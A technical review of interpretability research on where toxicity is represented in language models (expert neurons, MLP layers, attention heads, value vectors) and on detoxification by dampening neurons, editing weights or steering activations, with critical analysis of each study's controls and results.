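Suau and colleagues define "neuron" more broadly than the hidden units discussed so far, counting every output of every linear layer outside attention. Each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers has 6,400 hidden units and 1,600 outputs from the second weight matrix, which gives 384,000 neurons across the model. The second-matrix outputs, a fifth of the total, would not count as neurons under the narrower definition.

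An output unit of the second matrix is one coordinate of the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream. It has no value vector of its own, and dampening it shrinks that coordinate in every hidden unit's contribution.

In gated models, the search treats the two factors of a neuron's activation, f(k_i · x) and u_i · x, as separate units. Mistral-7B therefore has 14,336 + 14,336 + 4,096 units per layer, for a total of 1,048,576, compared with 458,752 hidden neurons. If both factors of a neuron qualify as experts, an intervention weakens that neuron twice. For example, halving both k_i · x and u_i · x cuts the activation to a quarter or less when k_i · x is positive. The number of experts in a model is therefore not comparable with the number of toxic value vectors that Yang and colleagues counted.

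### A detector need not be a cause

The text that activates a neuron can differ from the words it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a component that promotes words about war but responds to business text. Similarly, a neuron that detects insults could help a model of web text predict the reply, which might be another insult, an apology or a moderator's warning.

The method also can't distinguish neurons that recognise toxic text from neurons that help produce it. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even when it is reading someone else's comment. In "You stupid liar", a neuron that peaks at "You" may be raising the probability of "stupid", whereas one that peaks at "stupid" has more likely recognised the word. The method scores both in the same way because it uses only the size of the peak. Recording the peak's position as well would help to separate them.

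Some neurons may score well because of features that merely accompany abuse. Hostile comments often address the reader directly and use slang, and a neuron that responds to either could have an AUROC above 0.5. Other neurons may respond to a signal that an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream but have little effect on the output themselves. The search can also miss neurons that do promote toxic text. A neuron that promotes swearing only after one stock phrase would be inactive on most of the 500 toxic sentences and could score close to 0.5.

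To check that their experts contribute to toxic output, Suau and colleagues compared them with random neurons in MPT-7B. Halving the responses of a well-chosen number of top experts cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity from 5.98 to 6.90. Halving the responses of random sets of neurons, in five runs, also raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged. They conclude that the experts are "toxicity-generating neurons".

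The random-neuron control rules out the possibility that any damage to the model lowers its toxicity score. It is much weaker evidence about individual neurons, since a set of hundreds or thousands of experts could include only a few that cause toxicity. Random neurons also differ from experts in how they respond to every feature that accompanies toxicity, including slang and direct address, so dampening the experts may work partly by making the model more formal. A stricter control would use neurons that detect slang but not abuse, taken from the same layers as the experts.

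### Tests of where toxicity is located

A list of experts does not show whether toxicity depends on a particular part of the network. Three later studies address this question, and each reports a different location.

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, used causal tracing, which tests components by intervening on them. They chose 1,298 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that looked harmless (a toxicity score below 0.5) but led to continuations averaging above 0.5. For each prompt, they ran GPT-2-XL normally and stored its internal states. They then added noise to the embeddings of the phrase that Perspective scored as most toxic, which makes the original toxic continuation less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with part of the network restored to its stored, clean state. The effect of that part is

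indirect effect = P(r | noise, part restored) − P(r | noise)

where r is the first token of the toxic continuation. If noise cuts the probability of an insult from 30% to 5%, and restoring some MLP outputs brings it back to 20%, the indirect effect of those outputs is 15 percentage points.

For most prompts, the effect was highest in the first six of the 48 layers. This boundary is approximate, because Das and colleagues restored MLP outputs in blocks of ten layers in the example they plot. The test may also favour early layers, because the noise enters at the embeddings and restoring the first few layers undoes much of it before the rest of the network uses the damaged input. The result is good evidence that these layers help the model interpret the phrase that sets off the abuse, but weaker evidence that they choose the abusive word.

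Das and colleagues then changed the weights with MEMIT, a method that rewrites MLP layers so that a given phrase leads to a new continuation. If toxicity were stored in the traced layers, they should have been the best ones to edit. With a stock refusal as the new continuation, editing several layers at once gave these results:

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
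| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Layers chosen by causal tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Random layers from the whole network | 28.6% | 106.1 |

The reduction reported in the abstract, from 62.86% to 28.61%, comes from editing random layers, and part of it occurs because the edit damages the model's output. One continuation from the random edit consists mostly of the words "provocative prompts" repeated. On a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 rated the text's coherence at 2.73, compared with 3.29 for the traced layers. Perplexity is almost the same for both edits, so it doesn't measure this difference.

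Tracing was more useful for deletion, in which the edit lowers the probability of the toxic token without supplying a replacement. On the same 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4 and a coherence rating of 3.82. Deletion in random early layers left 19.4% toxic, but perplexity rose to 125.9 and coherence was slightly lower, at 3.69. Tracing therefore helped preserve the quality of the text but did not produce the largest drop in toxicity. Das and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for factual knowledge in 2023. Das and colleagues tested their edits only on the prompts they had edited.

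Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, searched attention heads instead. They ranked heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS:

PNS = P(the text would not be toxic without feature Z, and would be toxic with it)

This is a statement about what would happen under two different conditions, and no one can observe both for the same text. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound from ordinary recordings. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output z and a 32-number summary c of what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. The head's score is

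(1/2σ²) Σ_i [ (β · z_i)² + 2(β · z_i)(γ · c_i) ]

where β and γ are the fitted coefficients, σ² is the variance of the prediction error, and z_i and c_i are measured from their averages. A head scores highly if its output explains much of the variation in the label.

The label describes the sentence the model reads, and the calculation doesn't switch off any heads. Despite its name, the score is closer to a detector score, corrected for shared content, than to a measured cause. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim full causal identification, and they cite as empirical support a separate test that masks heads step by step.

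Their interventions did lower toxicity. In LLaMA-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, they selected between 5 and 36 heads by PNS and shifted each head's output from its average on toxic sentences towards its average on non-toxic ones. They also applied the same shift to heads chosen by the accuracy of a linear probe. The PNS heads gave lower Detoxify scores than the probe's heads in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.011 to 0.053, but in several cases the difference was smaller than the reported variation between runs. For LLaMA-3-8B on rewritten sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, the score was 0.250 without intervention, 0.208 with the probe's heads and 0.183 with the PNS heads. In a blind human evaluation of 60 samples from LLaMA-3-8B, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, equivalent to three or four fewer toxic texts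 if each condition had 60.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 18 of the selected heads to raise their PNS scores. Fine-tuning alone reduced LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity on ToxiGen from 0.250 to 0.220. Combining fine-tuning with the shift on 36 heads during generation reduced it to 0.169.

These results don't show that toxicity is located in attention, because the search didn't include MLP neurons. Shifting a head's output also adds a new vector to the residual stream. If that vector points away from abusive words, it can reduce toxicity even if the head had no part in producing them. The experiments also don't identify a small set of heads that is sufficient. On ParaDetox, LLaMA-3-8B's score fell from 0.386 with 18 heads to 0.364 with 36 and 0.323 with 72, while in Qwen-7B, 72 heads worked less well than 36.

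*Where Does Toxicity Live?* covers both attention and MLP layers, in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One of its two searches runs 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts through a model, averages each layer's activations for the two groups, and adds up the absolute differences:

S = Σ_j |μ_toxic,j − μ_neutral,j|

In Qwen2.5, the early MLP layers and some of the last ones stood out. In Phi-2, the early differences were in both attention and MLP layers, and the late ones were mainly in MLP layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the late differences were mainly in attention layers.

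This score doesn't adjust for the normal size of a layer's activations, so a layer with large activations can rank highly without being especially sensitive to toxicity. The paper also reports that a small group of neurons accounts for most of the difference within high-scoring layers. That group is defined as the 10% of neurons with the largest differences, so it will tend to account for a disproportionate share. Even if the differences were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the top 10% would account for about 26% of the total absolute difference.

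The second search measures how strongly each layer affects the model's confidence about its next token, and picks the layers where toxic text increases this effect the most. It selected layers 0 to 6 in TinyLlama and layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B, with attention and MLP layers at similar depths. But a model can be confident about a polite reply or a rude one. Most of the five models had been trained to follow instructions, so a layer that reacts to a toxic prompt may be helping to produce a refusal.

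Editing MLP layers seemed to work better than editing attention, although the evidence is mixed. Small weight edits to MLP layers reduced the share of outputs that PolyGuard, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Equivalent edits to attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, but were an improvement according to another classifier, LlamaGuard. Even on the unedited Llama model, PolyGuard flagged 37.8% of outputs and LlamaGuard only 2.2%. Much stronger edits to ten MLP layers in that model brought both figures to zero, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297, so the model was no longer writing coherent text.

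The paper also reports that scaling down the selected layers during generation reduced toxicity by 25% on average. In its table, adaptive scaling of Llama-3.2-3B's MLP layers raised perplexity on ParaDetox from 13.6 to 139.3, even though the paper describes this and the other gentler versions of the intervention as safe for fluency. The perplexity measurements are also unstable. For unmodified Gemma on ParaDetox, the table gives values from 7.7 to 32.5, which should be identical if the model and text were the same. The paper doesn't compare the selected layers with randomly chosen ones, a comparison that was revealing in GPT-2-XL.

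### Whether all three locations could be right

| Study | Models | Parts searched | Basis for the location | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Attention and MLP layers | Recovery of a toxic word after noise | First six MLP layers |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models, 7–8 billion parameters | Attention heads only | Prediction of the toxicity label | 5 to 36 heads |
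| *Where Does Toxicity Live?* | Five models, 1–3 billion parameters | Attention and MLP layers | Differences in activations and gradients | Varies by model |

All three studies could be right about the parts they identify. Early MLP layers might detect that a phrase is hostile or sexual, attention heads might carry that information to the position where the model predicts the next word, and later MLP neurons might promote the abusive word. This would fit with Lee and colleagues' toxic value vectors, which came from the second half of GPT-2 medium. It is only a hypothesis, because no two studies applied the same test to the same model.

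The evidence does not support a general claim that toxicity is located in early MLP layers, since Llama-3.2-3B's highest-scoring layers were late. The opposite results for attention are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues shifted a few selected heads in a chosen direction, whereas the edits in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* changed the output weights of entire attention layers. The second intervention is cruder, so it could fail even if some heads in those layers promote toxicity.

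To settle the question, an experiment would have to run all of the searches on one model and apply the same intervention to each set of components, with random sets of the same size and depth as a control. It would also have to check the output for gibberish, because without that check the random edits to GPT-2-XL would have looked like the best result.

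## Adding and subtracting value vectors during generation

Once researchers know which vectors promote harmless or abusive words, the quickest way to use them is to add more of the harmless vectors to the residual stream, or subtract a toxic one from it, while the model generates text. Neither change alters the stored weights, so both are easy to switch off.

### Strengthening harmless concepts

Geva and colleagues chose to strengthen harmless vectors because of how MLP layers seem to select a word. In GPT-2 medium, they examined the ten largest contributions in a layer. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the strongest of these added 8.5 to its logit on average. When a token lost first place, the ten contributions to its logit averaged only 0.1. Tokens seem to lose first place because the logits of other tokens rise, so promoting polite words might displace abusive ones.

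Because softmax normalizes over all words, an intervention can make an insult less likely without changing its logit. Suppose an insult has a probability of 20%, some polite words share 10%, and all other words share 70%. Adding 3 to the logits of the polite words multiplies their weight before normalization by e³, or about 20.1, and the insult's probability falls to about 7%. But the polite words now share 69%, whether or not they fit the sentence.

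Geva and colleagues picked the ten vectors by hand from layers 14 to 23 and did not try to optimise the choice. Two of the vectors promote variants of "thank", one promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and another promotes "should", "MUST" and "ought". During generation, they set all ten activations to 3, which is high for this model.

They also selected vectors automatically by joining each vector's top 30 tokens into one text, scoring it with Perspective, and drawing ten vectors at random from those scoring below 0.1. For comparison, they tested self-debiasing and a word filter, which prevents the model from generating banned words. Self-debiasing adds text to the prompt that encourages toxic output, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probabilities in the real continuation.

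| Intervention | Toxic continuations | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically chosen vectors | 52.7% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 16.3% | not reported |

Geva and colleagues report relative reductions in toxicity of 47% for the hand-picked vectors, 37% for self-debiasing and 20% for the word filter. The filter barely reduced threats, presumably because a threat can consist entirely of ordinary words.

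The automatically chosen vectors reduced toxicity by only 10%. Most value vectors probably promote nothing offensive and would pass the test of scoring below 0.1, so this condition is close to a control with random vectors. The small reduction suggests that disturbing the model isn't enough by itself and that the content of the hand-picked vectors matters. The control is imperfect because the hand-picked vectors also disturbed the model more, raising perplexity by 3.6 points compared with 2.1 for the automatically chosen ones.

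### Subtracting a toxic direction

Lee and colleagues took the opposite approach. At each step of generation, they subtracted a toxic vector w from the residual stream at the last layer:

x ← x − α w

The number α sets how strongly a vector is added or subtracted. They tried three vectors in GPT-2 medium: the toxicity probe, the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19, and the first singular vector of their 128 toxic value vectors.

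| Vector subtracted | Toxicity score | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Toxicity probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| First singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |

Of the three vectors, the probe worked best and the single value vector worst, perhaps because the probe and the singular vector each combine several kinds of toxicity. DPO did somewhat better than all three, with a score of 0.208.

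Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so the formula for a single neuron's effect applies almost directly there. Subtracting αw multiplies the unnormalised probability of a token t by roughly exp(−α e_t · w), a factor that depends on the token but not on the context. Subtraction at the last layer therefore acts roughly like a word filter, with the vocabulary projection of w determining which tokens are penalised and by how much. It also raises the unnormalised probability of tokens whose embeddings point away from w.

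When Lee and colleagues subtracted the value vector, GPT-2's first choice after the prompt "Holy" changed from "sh*t" to "Cow", with "Grail" second. After "You are such a piece of", the first choice changed from "sh*t" to "work". But "sh*t" was still the second choice, so the model would avoid it here if it always picked its top token, though it could still write it if it sampled at random.

### Choosing the strength

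Lee and colleagues chose α so that perplexity would be similar to that of their DPO model, which was 23.34. This makes the toxicity scores easier to compare, since each method pays about the same price in perplexity. It also means that 0.245 is not the lowest score the probe can reach. Yang and colleagues repeated the subtraction in four models, each with its own probe, and tested a larger α as well:

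| Model | α | Toxicity score | Perplexity (converted from log perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0 / 30 / 40 | 0.545 / 0.310 / 0.250 | 21.8 / 24.3 / 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0.496 / 0.335 / 0.267 | 7.0 / 15.2 / 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0.488 / 0.260 / 0.251 | 100 / 250 / 281 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 / 5 / 7 | 0.507 / 0.350 / 0.319 | 5.8 / 9.3 / 13.9 |

A larger α always lowered toxicity and raised perplexity, but as α grew, perplexity rose more for each unit of toxicity removed. In GPT-2, the first 30 units of α reduced toxicity by 0.235 and raised perplexity by 2.5 points. The next 10 reduced toxicity by only 0.060 and raised perplexity by another 3.9 points.

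Normalisation helps explain why. As α grows, −αw makes up more of the residual stream, and rescaling the total shrinks the information the model has computed about the context. With a large enough α, the model would make nearly the same prediction after every prompt.

Yang and colleagues say they selected the middle value of α to preserve perplexity and F1, but in Llama that value more than doubled perplexity and reduced F1 from 0.225 to 0.187. DPO raised Llama's perplexity almost as much. The α values can't be compared between models, because their effect depends on the lengths of the probe and the residual stream. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) object to steering methods partly because researchers have to retune them for each model family.

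### Subtracting a vector is not the same as lowering an activation

It is tempting to describe the experiment with neuron 770 as "turning down" the neuron. Subtracting its value vector does something different, which is clear from the neuron's contribution to the final residual stream:

- No intervention: m_i v_i
- Multiplying the activation by c: c m_i v_i
- Subtracting α v_i: (m_i − α) v_i

If the neuron's activation m_i is close to 0, multiplying it by any c between 0 and 1 changes almost nothing, but subtraction still adds −α v_i.

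Take an insult with e_w · v_i = 1 and let α = 2. The neuron's direct effect on the insult's logit is:

| Intervention | Neuron active (m_i = 2) | Neuron silent (m_i = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 0 |
| Zeroing the activation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 2v_i | 0 | −2 |

Zeroing and subtraction have the same effect when the neuron is active. When it is inactive, subtraction still cuts the insult's weight to about 14% of its original value, even if other neurons were promoting it. A GPT-2 neuron can't produce this reduction itself, because its activation can't fall below about −0.17.

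On the challenge prompts, 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons were typically silent (their average activation was negative), including most of those whose value vectors are closest to the probe. The drop in toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 therefore shows that subtracting v_i reduces toxicity, but not that neuron 770 caused a third of it. Zeroing the neuron could have a much smaller effect.

Geva and colleagues' experiment is also close to adding a fixed vector. Setting an activation to 3 adds (3 − m_i) v_i, and since m_i is usually near zero, the added vector is almost the same at every token. The key vector no longer has any effect because the activation is fixed.

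Adding or subtracting a vector at the last layer also takes effect later than zeroing a neuron's activation. Neuron 770 is in layer 19, so layers 20 to 22 have already used its output by the time the last layer runs. Zeroing its activation would change what those layers receive.

A fixed subtraction also affects harmless text. Neuron 770 promotes "garbage" and "trash", so subtracting its value vector makes these words less likely in an article about recycling, even if the neuron never activates. Lee and colleagues found that enlarging seven toxic key vectors tenfold restored the DPO model's toxicity but left its perplexity at 23.3. They think this is because scaling a key, unlike subtracting a vector, doesn't alter the residual stream directly. If the key doesn't match the input, the dot product is negative, and multiplying it by ten generally brings GELU's output closer to zero. The change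 may therefore rarely have had any effect on Wikipedia text.

### Subtracting only when there is something to remove

One way to limit the side effects is to make the subtraction conditional on the model's internal state. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared this with zeroing and with constant subtraction, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector that determines its activation and a decoder vector that is the direction it contributes, much like a neuron's key and value vectors.

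Zeroing toxic features lowered the Detoxify score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma-2-2B. Constant subtraction lowered it far more. In GPT-2 small, subtracting one layer 5 feature at strengths of 2 and 2.5 brought the score close to zero, where a strength of 1 means subtracting the largest amount the feature contributed on the autoencoder's training data. But a judge model rated almost all of GPT-2's continuations as incoherent at strengths from 1.5 to 2.5, so the score was near zero mostly because the text no longer made sense. Average results on seven standard benchmarks stayed stable, which suggests that such benchmarks can fail to detect severe damage to a model's writing.

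Gemma coped much better. Constant subtraction reduced its score to 0.11, and its fluency stayed about the same.

In the conditional versions, Goyal and colleagues subtracted a feature's vector only if the feature's response exceeded 10% of its maximum. One version subtracted the vector across the whole input if any token passed this threshold, and the other subtracted it only at the tokens that passed. In GPT-2, both versions reduced toxicity less than constant subtraction but left more of the text at least partly coherent. In Gemma, subtracting only at the tokens that passed the threshold in layer 20 gave the best result of all, so adding a condition doesn't always weaken the intervention.

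*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) adjusts the amount instead. Its method removes a share β of whatever toxic component the final hidden state h already has. For one direction v of length 1, this is

h ← h − β (v · h) v

and the same formula extends to several directions at once. If h has no component along v, nothing changes. But if h already points away from v, the formula reduces that component too, which moves the state back towards toxic words. A fixed subtraction never does this.

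### Matching the vector to the kind of toxicity

A single toxicity probe may mostly reflect the kinds of abuse that are common in its training data. One response is to use a different vector for each kind. *SafeSteer* (2025) computes one for each category of harm by subtracting the average attention activations on unsafe texts from the average on safe texts. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) develops a version for toxicity probes, called domain adaptive toxicity probe vector intervention.

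Their copy of the Jigsaw data has 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 attacks on identity groups and 478 threats. They trained a probe for each of these categories and a fifth, "other", on 5,707 toxic comments that belonged to none of them. To keep the probes w_i distinct, they added a penalty to the classification loss L_C:

L = L_C + 0.01 Σ_{i<j} |cos(w_i, w_j)|

This reduced the average similarity between probes from about 36% to 25%, though the insult and obscenity probes still had a cosine similarity of about 0.7.

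At each generation step, DAPI does the following:

1. It averages the hidden states over all token positions, just before the last MLP layer.
2. It picks the probe with the highest cosine similarity to this average. If even the highest is negative, it subtracts nothing.
3. Otherwise, it subtracts α w_i from the last hidden state of the current token. It sets α according to how much a trial subtraction changes the model's next-token probabilities.

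In GPT-2 large, DAPI reduced the average Perspective score on the challenge prompts from 0.415 to 0.089, compared with 0.224 for a single probe. The single probe may have been a weak baseline, because it classified only 91% of validation comments correctly in a dataset where 90.4% are non-toxic.

Cho and colleagues also grouped the prompts by their highest-scoring category and compared a single probe with several, this time with a fixed α:

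| Category of prompt | No intervention | Single probe | Several probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The single probe reduced toxicity by 41% on threats and 32% on identity attacks, so their statement that it "failed to detoxify" these two rare categories is too strong. The results still support their main point, because using several probes helped much more with the rare categories than with obscenity. But it also helped a lot with insults, which are common in the training data, so imbalance in that data can't be the whole explanation.

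Much of the benefit came from the "other" probe. When Cho and colleagues left it out, with α fixed, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.274, which is worse than the single probe's score. The named categories evidently miss much of what Perspective scores as toxic.

DAPI's perplexity is 18.78, compared with 18.77 for the unmodified model, probably because DAPI rarely subtracts anything when processing Wikipedia text. In the version without the "other" probe, perplexity matched the unmodified model's to four decimal places. When Cho and colleagues forced a subtraction even at negative similarities, it rose to 21.9. The low perplexity is therefore good evidence that DAPI leaves harmless text alone, but it is little evidence about the quality of the text when DAPI does intervene. In a more informative human evaluation, four specialists compared continuations of 100 challenge prompts and found DAPI's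 less toxic than the unmodified model's and equally natural.

The category vectors can still suppress legitimate subjects. The top tokens for the identity probe are "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are mostly ordinary names for people. Subtracting this vector makes the model less likely to mention them, even without hostility. The threat probe has "deaths" and "fatalities" near the top of its list, words needed in a news report about a road accident.

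## Zeroing and dampening expert neurons

Subtracting a value vector changes what the model writes even when the neuron it came from is inactive. Weakening the neuron itself is a narrower intervention because it mostly affects text that the neuron responds to. Suau and colleagues tested three ways of weakening their expert neurons, all of which change the neuron's response z before the non-linearity.

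### Zeroing, constant dampening and AurA

Zeroing takes the k neurons with the highest AUROC and removes their response:

z_m ← 0

Constant dampening also takes the top k, but multiplies every response by the same factor α, between 0 and 1:

z_m ← α z_m

Someone has to choose k for both methods, and α as well for constant dampening. The best k differs between models, so each new model needs a search in which researchers generate and score text at many settings. Suau and colleagues designed a third rule, AurA (short for AUROC adaptation), to avoid this search. It applies to every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, and the neuron's own AUROC sets the factor:

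z_m ← α_m z_m, with α_m = 1 − 2(AUROC_m − 0.5)

The factor is 1 for a neuron that ranks sentences no better than chance, which leaves its response unchanged, and 0 for a perfect classifier, which zeroes it. Between these extremes, each 0.1 increase in AUROC reduces the response by another fifth of its original value.

For example, AurA multiplies the response of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 by 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4. If an insult produces a response of 2.5, AurA reduces it to 1.0, and GELU then gives an activation of 0.84 instead of about 2.48. The activation falls to 34% of its original value, slightly lower than the factor of 0.4 suggests. If the neuron's value vector has a dot product of 1 with the embedding of some swear word, the neuron directly multiplies that word's unnormalised probability by 2.3 instead of about 12.

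Dampening can also affect text that the neuron doesn't respond to. Suppose a harmless sentence gives the neuron a response of −3, which GELU turns into −0.004, so the neuron contributes almost nothing. If AurA scales the response by 0.4, to −1.2, GELU turns it into −0.14, and the neuron now subtracts a little of its value vector. This helps slightly if the vector promotes insults, and otherwise adds noise. Zeroing avoids this side effect because GELU turns 0 into 0. Scaling the value vector by 0.4 instead would also avoid it, because the neuron's contribution would shrink by the same factor whatever its sign. The effect is tiny for one neuron, but AurA changes a large part of the network, and Suau and colleagues do not measure how much of their result comes from it.

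### Writing the factor into the weights

A developer doesn't need to intervene while the model runs. The response of neuron m is z_m = w_m · x + b_m, where w_m is the row of input weights and b_m is a constant bias. Multiplying the response by α_m gives

α_m (w_m · x + b_m) = (α_m w_m) · x + α_m b_m

so it is enough to multiply the row and the bias by α_m once and save the result. If the response of 2.5 consists of 2.3 from the weights and 0.2 from the bias, a factor of 0.4 turns these into 0.92 and 0.08, which add up to 1.0. Scaling only the weights would give 1.12.

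The edited model has the same size and speed as the original and runs on the same software. Anyone who knows the factors can undo the edit by dividing by them, unless a factor is exactly 0.

### The comparison on MPT-7B

Suau and colleagues compared the three methods in most detail on MPT-7B:

| Intervention | Neurons changed | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | – | 5.98 |
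| Zeroing | best k | 1.1 times | 6.04 |
| Zeroing | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | over 1,000 |
| Constant dampening, best α | best k | 2.3 times | 6.90 |
| Constant dampening, best α | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | over 1,000 |
| AurA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times | 6.32 |

Zeroing a small number of experts lowered toxicity slightly, but beyond about 2,000 experts, perplexity and toxicity both rose. Suau and colleagues don't explain the rise in toxicity. A set that large may include neurons that respond to abuse by making abusive words less likely, and zeroing those would make the output more toxic.

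Halving the responses rather than removing them worked much better, and the model tolerated it for up to about 4,000 experts. The best setting reduced toxicity more than AurA but raised perplexity by 0.92 points, compared with AurA's 0.34. It is hard to say which method is better at the same perplexity, because the table doesn't give constant dampening's result at 6.32. The comparison also favours the tuned methods, since the researchers chose k and α using the same toxicity and perplexity measurements they report.

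The table's perplexity of over 1,000 for constant dampening must refer to a particular factor α, most likely the 0.5 that worked best on a smaller set. Dampening with α = 1 changes nothing, so a factor close enough to 1 must leave perplexity near 5.98 however many neurons it applies to.

### Why AurA can change so many neurons

Zeroing every neuron above 0.5 destroys the model mainly because so many neurons pass that threshold. In MPT-7B, about 330,000 would pass it by chance. These neurons include outputs of each layer's second weight matrix, so zeroing them also prevents the MLP layers from writing to some coordinates of the residual stream.

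Most of these units have little to do with toxicity, and AurA barely changes them. For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons above the threshold, all responding equally strongly. Ten are strong experts with an AUROC of 0.85, and the other 990 have an AUROC of 0.52. AurA multiplies the strong experts' responses by 0.3 and the others' by 0.96. This removes 70% of the strong experts' response but less than 5% of the layer's total response. Multiplying all 1,000 responses by 0.3 would remove 70% of the total.

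Suau and colleagues similarly conjecture that a dampened neuron still passes on some information about the context, so later layers receive something close to their normal input. This would also explain why more neurons can be dampened by a constant factor than zeroed before the model degrades.

Together, the weak experts still account for most of the response that AurA removes in the imaginary layer, because there are 99 times as many of them. If this is also true in real models, some of the rise in perplexity probably comes from dampening neurons that have nothing to do with toxicity. Suau and colleagues used random neurons as a control for constant dampening but not for AurA. Assigning AurA's factors to neurons at random would separate the effect of choosing the right neurons from the effect of slightly weakening half the network.

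### Toxicity in models from 1.5 to 40 billion parameters

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on a range of models using 5,000 prompts sampled from RealToxicityPrompts. They used a RoBERTa classifier to measure toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25. For zeroing, they searched for the k that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2 points.

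| Model | No intervention | Zeroing, best k | AurA | Reduction with AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 1.3 times |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 2.1 times |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 1.8 times |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 1.7 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 2.2 times |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 1.6 times |
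| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 1.6 times |

AurA reduced toxicity in every model, but least in GPT-2-XL, which also has the weakest top expert. In the two families with more than one size, Falcon and MPT, AurA worked less well on the larger model. The larger models have more experts, but their best experts aren't better classifiers, so AurA doesn't dampen any of them more strongly.

Suau and colleagues also tested DExperts on GPT-2-XL. This older method adjusts each word's probability using two other models, one fine-tuned on hateful text and one on harmless text. It reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.2, slightly less than AurA, and needs all three models in memory.

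AurA seems to work much better on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. Across the seven models, it reduced the score by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3 on non-toxic prompts, but only 1.1 to 1.5 on toxic ones. Some of this gap may arise because the score measures the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If 20% of the continuations of an abusive prompt are toxic, that chance is 99.6%, and halving the rate to 10% only lowers it to 93%. For a milder prompt, halving a rate of 1% lowers the chance from 22% to 12%. AurA may therefore help more with the worst prompts than it appears to.

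The reductions were smaller, between 1.2 and 1.6 times, on HONEST, a benchmark that counts completions containing words from a list of hurtful terms. HONEST's sentences are simple and made from templates or by similar means, so fewer completions may have contained the kind of abuse found in Jigsaw's comments.

Suau and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations from each model with and without AurA, using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts. On average, annotators found AurA's text less toxic in 35% of cases, more toxic in 14%, and no different in 51%. Suau and colleagues summarise this as about two times less toxic. But the annotators only judged which text was more toxic, so the result shows how often AurA reduced toxicity, not by how much.

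Human evaluation gives only weak evidence that AurA reduces toxicity in GPT-2-XL. Annotators judged AurA's text less toxic in 28% of cases, more toxic in 23%, and saw no difference in 49%. The paper marks this result as statistically significant, but its test compares the three answers with an even split, and most of the deviation comes from the "no difference" answers.

The same annotators found AurA's text less coherent than the original in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. The decline was largest for Llama 2, where they found AurA's text less coherent in 50% of cases and more coherent in 7%. Llama 2's perplexity also rose by 1.98 points, the largest increase with AurA in any model.

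### The exception in gated models

Tuned zeroing reduced toxicity more than AurA did on two models, by a factor of 3.7 compared with 2.2 on Mistral-7B and 2.9 compared with 1.7 on Llama 2. Perplexity was no worse with zeroing than with AurA, at 6.78 compared with 6.96 on Mistral-7B and 7.92 compared with 7.96 on Llama 2. However, zeroing lowered Llama 2's score on a set of reasoning tasks by about 4 points, while AurA had almost no effect on it.

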